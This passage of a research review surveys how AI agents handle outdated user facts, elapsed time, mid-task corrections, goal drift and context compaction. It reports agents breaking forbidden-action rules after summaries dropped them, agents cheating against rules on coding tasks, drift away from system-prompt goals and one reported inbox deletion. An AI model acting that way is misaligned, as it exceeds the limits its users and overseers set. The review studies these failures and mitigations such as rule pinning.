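The facts an assistant stores about a user go out of date one at a time, often because of an event the user mentions only in passing, whereas the comparisons used to train a reward model go out of date for many people at once. For example, a user tells an assistant that she cycles to work every day and asks what gear to buy. Months later, she says she has broken her leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. She never says that she has stopped cycling, but an assistant planning her commute that week should not recommend the bicycle.

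Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict: a new fact makes an old one invalid, although nobody says so. Their definition has two conditions. The first is

mₙ ⊨ ¬vₒ(a), given K

Here vₒ(a) is the value that an earlier message gave to the user's attribute a, such as how she gets to work, mₙ is the new message, and K is ordinary knowledge of the world. The first condition is that mₙ and K together imply that the old value no longer holds. The second is that no message since the earlier one has negated the old value, corrected it or marked it as out of date. A message such as "I no longer cycle" would fail the second condition because it makes the conflict explicit.

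In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland, without saying that she has left Seattle. In a Type II conflict, the new message changes one attribute, which invalidates a fact about another. The broken leg is an example, because the message is about the user's health and the outdated fact is about her commute. The traveller's case is another, because news of her father's operation invalidates a note about her dates.

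Some of these inferences are only probable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot and blames the dry heat. The assistant should infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, though someone on holiday could write the same message.

### Building and marking the test

STALE contains 400 scenarios, half of each type. One language model wrote an old statement about an invented user, starting from a list of 104 attributes such as bedtime and debt. Another wrote a later statement that conflicted with it. A model screened the pairs, and at least one researcher reviewed every scenario in the benchmark. Language models then turned each statement into a short chat between a user and an assistant. Chao and colleagues placed the two chats among 48 others on unrelated matters, after removing any that might bear on the changed fact. The resulting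 history is about 150,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. The first tests what they call state resolution by asking directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work. The second tests premise resistance by assuming the old fact, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third tests implicit policy adaptation and mentions neither fact. The user asks for a commute plan for the week, and the assistant has to allow for the broken leg without a reminder. The researchers put each question to the model separately so that no question could reveal the answer to another.

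A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers. People independently marked 240 of them and agreed with the model on 230. In eight of the ten disagreements, the model failed an answer that people accepted, and seven of those eight answers were to the third kind of question. The marking is therefore slightly strict, especially on action. Another Gemini model wrote the questions, which might have favoured Gemini in the results, but the marker agreed with people about as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers (96.7%) as on GPT-5.4's (95.0%).

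A more serious weakness is that every scenario contains a conflict. An assistant that flagged every old fact as possibly outdated would pass all the recognition questions, and the benchmark would not penalise it for doubting facts that still held. Exaggerated doubt also does harm, as the calculation of when asking is worthwhile showed.

### Recognising a change without acting on it

The table shows the percentage of questions passed, with Type I conflicts before the slash and Type II after. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems that both used GPT-4o mini as their language model.

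| System | Recognises the change | Resists the false premise | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

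Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without a memory system. On Type I conflicts, it identified 92% of the outdated facts when asked but acted on the change in only 71% of scenarios. So in at least 21% of scenarios, it identified a fact as outdated when asked but still gave advice that ignored the change or was too vague to reflect it. Qwen3.5-27B did this in at least 37% of scenarios. An engineer who tested an assistant only by asking it for facts about the user would miss these failures.

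Models did far worse with false premises. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted them in 30% of Type I scenarios, and most other models almost never did. This result needs careful interpretation because a premise can also be new information. If the user says in June that she rides every day, perhaps her leg has healed. But Chao and colleagues dated the questions so that the new fact should still apply, and an answer only had to acknowledge that fact to pass. Asking "Has your leg healed?" would have been enough. An assistant that simply produces the maintenance plan has neither noticed that the user's premise conflicts with its records nor decided for a reason to trust the user over them.

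Most models did worse on Type II conflicts, where they had to work out that a change in one part of someone's life affects another. Chao and colleagues measured attention in two Qwen models, a rough measure of how much the processing of one passage draws on another. The models drew on both the old chat and the new one when processing the question, but drew very little on the old chat when processing the new one. This suggests that they did not connect the two facts when they read the second, and had to do so while answering. The models tended to pay relatively more attention to the new chat when they answered correctly. The samples were small, with at most 20 scenarios in each group, and attention does not show what caused an answer.

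### Finding the new fact and still using the old one

Of the five existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, only LightMem beat plain GPT-4o mini. The comparison slightly favours the plain model. The full history did not fit in its context window, so the researchers gave it a shorter version that left out unrelated chats and always included the two relevant ones.

They then traced where LightMem went wrong. When a new fact arrived, LightMem retrieved the three stored notes most closely related to it. The outdated note was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update, so the old and new notes usually both stayed in the store.

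On the 400 questions about action, LightMem retrieved the new fact 67.8% of the time (about 271 questions), but 78.6% of its answers to those questions (about 213) still failed. Nearly all of the other 129 answers failed too, so retrieval also mattered. But if LightMem had always retrieved the new fact and used it no better, its pass rate would have risen only from 15.5% to about 21%.

When the question presupposed the old fact, 99% of answers failed even when the system had retrieved the new fact. In one scenario, a user who had lived in Seattle was setting up utilities in Austin. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the system answered that the user had moved to Austin. But when asked for Seattle neighbourhood resources, it retrieved the old Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and began its answer with advice about Seattle.

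The ranking is a predictable result of searching by similarity. An old and a new statement about where someone lives match a question about her home about equally well, so the search does not favor the current one. In *StaleBench* (2026), which used real facts that had changed over time, such a search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. In *MemConflict* (2026), memory systems generally did worse when the question did not name the attribute that had changed, which gave them less to search for. All seven memory systems tested in *EvalMem* (2026) were less accurate on a dataset that stressed changing facts than on an older test of long conversations, by 7.3 percentage points on average.

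### Revising memories when a new fact arrives

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that resolves conflicts between old and new facts about the user when the new fact arrives, rather than waiting for a question. It stores facts in slots, such as "current commute mode" or "functional limitation", under ten broad areas of life.

When the cyclist mentions her broken leg, a language model extracts the new state and files it under health. If the same slot already held an older value, the system could refine or replace it at this point. This step would handle the move from Seattle to Portland, but it would miss the note about cycling, which is filed under transport.

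CUPMEM therefore searches for other facts that the change may have affected. A language model uses common sense to predict which areas are at risk, such as routines and transport when the user has a health limitation. The system collects notes from the slots that the new fact affects directly and from those it may affect indirectly. It adds a limited number of notes from other slots in case the prediction missed something.

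Next, a language model keeps each of these notes, replaces it, marks it as stale, or records that the current state is unknown. It marks the cycling note as stale and records the user's current commute as unknown, because nobody has said how she now gets to work. CUPMEM keeps the stale note as history but no longer treats it as true.

Later, somebody asks for a maintenance plan, assuming that the user rides every day. CUPMEM identifies this premise, checks it against the status of its notes and finds it outdated. It then blocks the premise and answers using only notes that are still active.

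With GPT-4o mini as the language model, this procedure raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Averaged over the two types of conflict, recognition rose from 20% to 90% and resistance to false premises from 0% to 77%. Action rose from 6% to only 38% (32% on Type I conflicts and 43% on Type II). Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the whole history without a memory system, averaged 63% on action. CUPMEM's lead in the overall score therefore comes from the questions that mention the old fact, on which an over-cautious system would also do well.

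A likely reason for the weak result on action is that a request for a commute plan contains no false premise to block, so the system has to work out that the plan depends on the user's health. Removing the cycling note stops the system from recommending the bicycle because of it, but does not ensure that it suggests something she can manage with a broken leg. Strict marking explains only a small part of the shortfall. In the human check, the marker failed about one in six of the action answers that people accepted. If it also failed one in six of CUPMEM's acceptable answers, the true scores would be about 38% and 52%.

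CUPMEM cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It also depends on a fixed list of slots, and Chao and colleagues describe it as a targeted prototype that does not cover arbitrary facts about a person. Each scenario in STALE has a single change, whereas a real illness might alter someone's work, travel and finances over several months. CUPMEM also would not help the fare-only travel agent, whose score does not depend on the dates.

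### Later methods and newer models

Two later methods have higher reported scores on STALE. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a repair step that raised a system's score from 68.6% to 73.6%, with the largest gain on action, which was CUPMEM's weak point. The method did not improve results on a harder set of scenarios that its developers wrote, so it is unclear how far the gain extends.

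*TRACE* (2026) reports that its method, used with a Gemini model, scored about 90% on Type II conflicts in two of three groups of scenarios. A comparison method called Static scored 78% and 70% on the same two groups. Those scores are also well above the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on Type II conflicts in the original test, so TRACE's method probably accounts for only part of the improvement over the original results.

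Newer models have also had trouble with implicit conflicts in other tests. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on English and Chinese dialogues, each followed by a message that implicitly conflicted with it, without telling the models to look for conflicts. On average, the models handled 19.8% of these messages correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 28.3% correctly, and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, 21.7%. These scores are not comparable with STALE's because the dialogues and marking differ, but they give no sign that the problem disappeared with the next generation of models.

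When the record does not settle which of two facts is current, the best response may be to ask the user or to choose an action she can reverse. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on such conflicts. The models often described the conflict without asking the question that would have changed their recommendation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was relatively good at noticing conflicts but less consistent in acting on them, much as in STALE.

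### Choosing an action with a misleading date

STALE tests the answers and advice that models give to invented users. A real user who received a cycling plan while her leg was in a cast would notice the mistake and ignore the plan. An agent that books things for her would act before she had that chance. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) had models choose between specific actions, which is a little closer to this situation. They compared each choice with a known correct answer, so they did not need a language model to mark it.

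In one scenario, the model has to book a meeting room. An up-to-date calendar entry in its prompt gives Room B, while a stored note gives Room A. Hu and Ramachandran tested four Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. When the note was plainly older, the smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the other three practically never did. They then made the note look more plausible in stages, partly by giving it a more recent date than the calendar entry. At the last stage, the models followed the note 63%, 72%, 93% and 100% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest.

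The larger models were easier to mislead because they could read the dates correctly and preferred the newer record. That preference is sensible, but it fails when the date on a record is wrong. A note dated one day later than the calendar entry was enough to mislead them. A memory system could cause this error if it rewrote an old note and gave it the date of the rewrite. Labelling the note as a stored memory removed the sudden effect of the later date.

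In a second set of scenarios, the prompt contained the outdated note but no current information, and the models acted on the note between 92% and 100% of the time. The stored value was the reasonable choice because the models had to pick one of three options and could not ask. They were in the position of the travel agent whose client told only her family about the operation, so these high rates are weaker evidence of a fault than they may seem.

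Adding information about each record helped all four models, and the two larger ones most. Settling the conflict before the models read the prompt brought all four close to perfect accuracy. That supports CUPMEM's basic idea, provided the conflict is settled correctly. The models were small and chose from a list, and no tool carried out the bookings.

### When the only sign is the time that has passed

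In STALE, the history contains a clue that something has changed. Often an agent has no such clue and knows at most how long ago it learned a fact. A person would recheck a share price after three hours but would not recheck the radius of the Earth after a year. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents make similar distinctions.

Cheng and colleagues wrote example conversations for 76 scenarios and had GPT-4o generate more. After filtering, 1,864 conversations remained. Each ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier lookup or by calling a tool again. They made three versions of each, identical except for the time gap before the last message. For slow-changing information, such as an airline's baggage rules, the typical gaps were three minutes, three days and three months. For fast-changing information,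 such as share prices, they were three seconds, three minutes and three hours.

Students and paid online workers judged what the agent should do in each version, on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool), with 1 and 2 for leaning towards one or the other. At least five people judged each version. The researchers discarded submissions from people who repeatedly wanted a new lookup after a short gap but not after a long one, since older information is no more likely to be current. They also dropped every version with an average score between 0.5 and 2.5, which left 3,016 of the 5,592 versions.

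The test therefore covers only cases on which people largely agreed, which makes low scores harder to excuse. But it measures whether an agent matches people's expectations, not whether the information had changed, so an agent could match the judges perfectly and still quote a baggage rule that the airline had changed that morning.

The score is the average of two rates:

½ × (share of wanted lookups made + share of unwanted lookups avoided)

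An agent that always calls the tool scores 50%, as does one that never calls it or decides at random. One that makes 80% of the wanted lookups and avoids half of the unwanted ones scores 65%. None of the 18 models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored higher, even with the time written at the start of every message. Without the times, the best model scored just above 55%.

If an agent understands timestamps, adding them should lead it to make more of the wanted lookups and fewer of the unwanted ones, but most models made more of both. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, which suggests that they used the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed. That estimate is unreliable because ten messages can take two minutes or two months.

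In a further test, the researchers stated the elapsed time, for example that two minutes had passed, so the models did not have to subtract dates. Most models did not improve, and the few that did gained no more than about four percentage points, so difficulty with subtraction does not explain the result. In six Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning, fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time. The models had the information but seldom considered it, like the agent in the earlier calculation that never discounts what it knows.

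### Prompts, further training and a separate clock

Cheng and colleagues first added a reminder to the prompt, which said that the environment might change and that the agent should be aware of the time elapsed. This had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules on when to call a tool considerably improved the scores of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the other models.

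Further training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. Each pair consisted of a tool call and a direct answer, and the training required a larger difference between the two when the judges had been surer. The researchers trained five open models with at most 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26. The models had therefore learned something more general than how long a particular kind of information stays current. But the other 26 scenarios came from the same generator and the same pool of judges, and the training taught the models those judges' views of what needs checking, whereas someone who trades shares for a living might want more frequent lookups.

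The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. *Words to World* (2026) provides some evidence on newer ones, though from a different kind of task. Its agents operated devices in a simulated home, where they had to wait, check conditions again and cancel scheduled actions that had become unsafe. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 tasks. OpenAI's Codex met them all in 8 tasks with each of two newer models, Astra and Sol. The difference means little with so few tasks, but even these agents mishandled timing in a third or more of them.

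In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried supplying the time without using the prompt. A timestamp in the prompt can get lost in a long context, and text from an untrusted source can contradict it. They instead converted the seconds since some event, such as the last lookup, into a set of numbers and fed these directly into the model's internal calculations. They left the original weights of a 3-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a small addition, about 0.3% of the total. In a typical task, the prompt specifies how long a stored result remains valid, and the model has to choose whether to reuse or refresh it.

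| Condition | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, no time given | 37.3% |
| Untrained model, time in the prompt | 37.4% |
| Trained model, time supplied separately | 93.1% |
| Same trained model, time set to zero | 55.1% |
| Same trained model, wrong times supplied | 33.2% |
| Model trained with the time in the prompt | 98.9% |

The untrained model gained nothing from a timestamp, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results for most models. After training, the separate clock worked well, but an ordinary timestamp worked better. When Siavoshian and colleagues gave the model with the separate clock a wrong elapsed time, taken from another example, it usually chose the action that would have been right for that time. The model did poorly when it had to judge whether a usage quota had reset, choosing correctly in 50.7% of cases. This kind of task had appeared in training only in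 combination with others.

A few lines of ordinary code solve every task in this benchmark, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend code for simple expiry checks. Code works here because the tasks specify how long each result remains valid. The traveller's note that her dates are flexible has no stated time limit. It might have stayed true for a year, but it stopped being true for the March flight when the surgeon scheduled the operation. The note's age could give her agent a reason to check, but the agent could learn the new date only from her calendar, her messages or the traveller herself.

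## Experiments on instructions that change or get lost

When the traveller tells her agent about a change, the agent still has to apply it to half-finished work. It also has to keep following every instruction that remains in force, perhaps for hours more. Researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately.

### Messages that arrive in the middle of a task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark built from 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. A language model rewrote each task as an incomplete or mistaken first request followed by one or more messages. Together, the request and messages had to mean the same as the original task, and leaving out any message had to change the correct answer. The researchers reviewed the rewritten tasks by hand.

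Each message is an addition, which supplies a detail that the first request lacked; a revision, which corrects a wrong detail such as a date; or a retraction, which removes a condition that the user no longer wants. To decide when to interrupt, the researchers ran each agent on the first request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, delivered the message and let the agent continue from the page it had reached.

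The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent achieved what the user finally wanted. In each pair separated by a slash, the first figure is for runs with the later message and the second is for runs without it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 / 13 | 54 / 2 | 52 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 13 | 41 / 4 | 39 / 26 |
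| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 / 12 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 2 | 19 / 13 |

The message helped every model, but even the best one failed on almost half the tasks. It is unclear how many of these failures the interruption caused, because the comparison runs lacked the message and so do not show how often a model would have succeeded with the full request from the start. Models also succeeded relatively often without a retraction, which suggests that the unwanted condition often did not change the answer, although the design required it to.

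Agents that adapted usually did so within about ten actions of the message. Additions hardly changed the average number of actions, but they made the models write more, from 38 extra tokens per task for a Qwen3 model to 1,699 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The extra writing was often wasted. Haiku, for example, produced most of its extra tokens on tasks it failed with or without the message. Retractions saved work, and Opus needed 12 actions on average instead of 20 because it could stop trying to satisfy a condition that no longer applied.

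Zou and colleagues also report that late interruptions harm smaller models more than larger ones. This finding is doubtful because Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical reported scores on every website at three of the four interruption points, which seems likely to be a copying error. In a test with several messages per task, Opus's success rate rose from 21% with one message to 42% with three. DeepSeek's fell slightly between two messages and three. The researchers interpret this drop as interference between updates, but the difference is a single task.

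One example shows how an agent can read a correction and still act on the old information. A user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university in Pittsburgh, and the agent enters the city centre as the starting point. The user then says the trip starts at Randyland, a local museum. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the form and recalculates the route before answering. The old starting point was on the web page as well as in the conversation, so the agent had to correct its earlier work as well as its plan.

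### Drift towards an earlier goal

An agent can also depart from a goal that nobody has changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift by having language models manage the portfolio of an invented investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the context window, contained the goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each simulated three-month step, the agent received prices and news and could buy or sell shares. Some shares were suited to cutting emissions and the others to making profits, so money spent on one goal was unavailable for the other.

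In some runs, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal without instructing it to switch. In others, the system prompt told it to pursue profit temporarily and return to cutting emissions once the firm's assets reached a certain value. The agent had to look up the firm's current assets itself and notice when they passed that threshold.

The researchers measured drift through action by comparing the agent's purchases with those in an undisturbed run. If it spent 80% of its budget on low-emission shares when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its drift score was 0.2. They measured drift through inaction by the fraction of the final portfolio still in the wrong group, again compared with an undisturbed run. This score applied only when the agent had first pursued the temporary goal and so had old shares to sell.

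Drift under pressure from emails and news depended heavily on how the prompt worded the goal. When the prompt simply named profit as the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet above 0.9. When the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal", drift almost disappeared.

The stronger wording was not enough to prevent drift after a temporary goal. Drift grew with the length of the first phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, never showing drift through action in 240 runs and selling nearly all its old shares even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. The other models were generally worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones. A travel-booking agent with the same weakness might book the right flight after a change of plan but leave the old hotel reservation in place.

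To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with repeated nonsense. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the models were imitating the pattern of their own earlier turns. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

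### Drift inherited from another agent

These models date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B)/T

where A is the money in shares that fit the goal, B is the money in shares that do not, and T is the total. A portfolio with 80% in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Unlike the earlier score for actions, which adds up purchases over the whole test, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

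Under pressure from emails and news, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked them to continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which write out their thinking before they act, usually identified the correct goal but had trouble restoring the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the inherited history included 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

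Another test more closely resembles a principal changing her mind. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal, without announcing the change in the conversation. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models generally adopted it. For the models that failed, the record of their earlier behaviour acted as outdated context, even though the system prompt contained the new goal.

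Some of the apparent drift came from an incomplete instruction. GPT-5-mini had trouble restoring the portfolio until the researchers stated that the budget included shares the firm already held, after which it did so consistently. Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the system prompt when a user message contradicted it, and found that success on this test poorly predicted resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did better on the test than most of the other models, yet readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. A developer therefore cannot infer from a short test of obedience how an agent will behave with a long and misleading history.

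### How compaction can lose a rule

In the trading simulation, the instruction stays in the context window throughout. Agents on longer tasks often lose the original text because of compaction, which replaces their earlier history with a summary to free room. The software around the model counts the tokens after each turn. When the count reaches a threshold, usually 90% to 95% of the window, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far, then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some products also keep the latest messages word for word, while others only delete old tool results.

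Suppose the traveller starts a long session by asking her agent to book a hotel and a hire car, and tells it to leave the Thursday flight alone. After many searches, the software compacts the history. The summary lists the hotels the agent has compared and the car it still has to book, but omits the flight because no current step involves it. When the agent later finds the Monday seat for $180 less, nothing in its context window forbids the change. The next summary will draw on this one, not the original conversation, so it cannot restore the rule.

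### The same rule under four conditions

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often such losses lead to forbidden actions. Each of nine tasks begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request for something the rule forbids. A program, rather than a model, checks the action the agent attempts. Chen compared runs with the rule in the full history, runs in which the software had compacted the history, and runs with no rule. In a fourth condition, the software pinned the rule, keeping its exact text outside the summary and reinserting it after compaction.

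The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 27 runs per model in each condition.

| Model | Rule present | History compacted | No rule | Rule pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0 | 59 | 37 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 59 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 41 | 56 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0 | 30 | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19 | 33 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 4 | 63 | 0 |
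| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| All seven | 0 | 30 | 47 | 0 |

Every model followed the rule whenever its text was visible. With no rule, the agents took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. Measured against that baseline, compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect. DeepSeek took the forbidden action in 16 of 27 runs after compaction and in 10 of 27 with no rule. Chen suggests from this that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference could be chance.

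In a further test with GLM-5.1, Chen examined whether violations came from the missing rule or from the length of the history. The model never broke the rule when a long history still contained it. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

GLM's perfect score in the table depended on its own summaries. GLM broke the rule in 53% of runs when DeepSeek wrote the summary, but no model exceeded 13% when GLM wrote it. After DeepSeek's summaries, violation rates ranged from 33% with Claude as the agent to 93% with DeepSeek itself. With 15 runs per combination, the evidence supports a large effect of the summariser and a smaller one of the agent, so Chen's conclusion that the summariser, rather than the agent, drives the failure is too strong.

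Compaction raised violations by about 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a required language, but by only about 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break the general norms because of their training, so losing the text does less harm. An agent could not learn from training that a traveller wants one flight left alone, so it depends on the text of that instruction, as it does for a spending limit.

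The rates also depend on how short the summary is. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Chen used a tight limit in the main experiment, so milder compaction would probably do less damage each time. But the damage can build up when compaction is repeated. In another test, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

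### Good task scores with missing limits

Compaction can remove these rules without lowering an agent's score on its task. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that take hours, such as reproducing the code behind research papers and rebuilding command-line programs without seeing their source. They varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. From the highest threshold to the lowest, the average number of compactions per run rose from two to about 15 for GPT-5.4 and from fewer than one to about five for Claude Opus 4.6.

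The scores of these two models hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, was more sensitive on the research papers, where it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Its score on the rebuilt programs stayed roughly flat. The researchers ran each task only twice per setting, so they could have missed small effects.

The instructions for rebuilding a program contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt asked the model to keep constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. A model counted the rules in each summary, and one of the researchers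 checked 110 summaries without seeing its verdicts. When they disagreed, the model had usually counted a missing rule as kept, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead cause the rule to be lost, because an agent already using a forbidden method has little reason to restate the ban in its summary. *Governance Decay* is better evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour, because the same models in that study obeyed the rule whenever they could read it.

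Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded coding sessions with real users in which compaction had occurred. A language model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force at that point and judged whether the next summary kept each one. It judged that 19% were missing, while a model from another developer judged that 24.5% were. Specifications of what to build were missing 6.2% of the time, compared with 35.9% for instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8% for instructions on what to leave alone.

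Salle and colleagues report much heavier losses on a benchmark called COMPINT, where constraints such as a ban on deleting emails before the user confirms survived compaction only about 17% of the time. The benchmark mostly used open models with smaller context windows, so this figure is hard to compare with the earlier one. But the email example is realistic, since one user has reported that her agent lost a similar instruction and began deleting her inbox.

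Salle and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the information is stored. If a summary omits a program's design, the agent can recover it from the half-finished code, but the code contains no record of an instruction such as "do not change the database." They also suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the limits.

Lost instructions are connected to proxies because an agent that takes its goal from a prompt holds much of that goal as text, and removing part of the text can leave it with a partial goal. The traveller's agent began with the hotel, the car and a limit on changing her flight, and ended with only the tasks it could complete. The summary is like the recommender system's proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because its length is limited and words used for a dormant rule are unavailable for current work.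 Developers who choose a compaction method by the resulting task scores will favour summaries that use every word for the task.

A benchmark that scores only the finished task also does not detect rules lost in an agent's summaries, because an agent that rebuilds a program correctly gets full marks on the tests either way. To find a lost rule, an evaluator has to compare the summary with the original instructions, as Salle and colleagues did, or later request something the rule forbids, as Chen did.

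### What a summary has to carry forward

Compaction harms task performance when the agent cannot recover the lost information. For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks in web research, coding and office work, keeping only those that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions and had one of twelve models condense the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent then resumed the task, limited to the number of actions that the successful run had taken after that point.

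On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks, compared with 68.5% when it used summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models. Part of the loss may come from the strict limit on actions, since an agent with its full history might also need more steps on a second attempt.

When the researchers stopped the run after three quarters of its actions instead of one quarter, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6% in web research but rose from 64.0% to 86.1% in coding. By the later point, a coding agent has saved much of its progress as changes to files, while a research agent's findings exist mainly in its history.

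Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by restarting coding runs from the partly changed files without a summary. The agent still solved 66.7% of the tasks stopped after a quarter of the run, slightly more than with a summary. Of those stopped after three quarters, it solved 71.9% without a summary and 86.1% with one. The files preserved the work, and the summary probably helped by recording what the files could not show, such as past decisions, rejected options and unfinished steps. This also helps reconcile the results with those of Salle and colleagues, whose agents worked mostly with files and had hours to recover what they had lost.

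The failed runs suggest that a good summary should record completed work and mark uncertain findings as uncertain. Agents whose summaries omitted critical information repeated finished steps more often, by 18.2 percentage points. In 56.7% of the runs that ended early, the summary had presented a tentative finding as settled, compared with 46.0% of the runs that used up their actions. For example, if a summary changed "the Thursday flight may be cancelled" to "the Thursday flight is cancelled", the agent could treat the cancellation as fact, with no sign that anyone should check it.

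The researchers carried the original instructions forward word for word, so the benchmark does not test whether agents lose the rules in them. An agent could therefore do well on the benchmark and still lose a limit that the user added halfway through the task.

### Restoring lost instructions and replacing outdated ones

Restoring the exact text of an instruction helps if the agent has lost it, but can do harm if the instruction is outdated. If the traveller later allows the agent to move her flight, pinning her January instruction would keep the old limit in force.

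Pinning has the best results so far for lost rules. It prevented every violation in the four-way comparison and added only about 47 tokens per compaction. It also did not make agents refuse too much. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of permitted requests, such as a purchase below the spending limit, compared with 90% when the rule was only somewhere in the history. Chen found that pinning still worked when the software pinned the relevant rule along with 15 others.

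Pinning requires somebody to identify the rule and quote it. A user might ask an agent in one message to pause for review, and show through her corrections in five others that she dislikes large changes. The software can pin the request to pause, but to pin the preference it would first have to turn the corrections into a rule, and it could get that rule wrong. Chen therefore does not include implicit constraints among those that pinning can protect.

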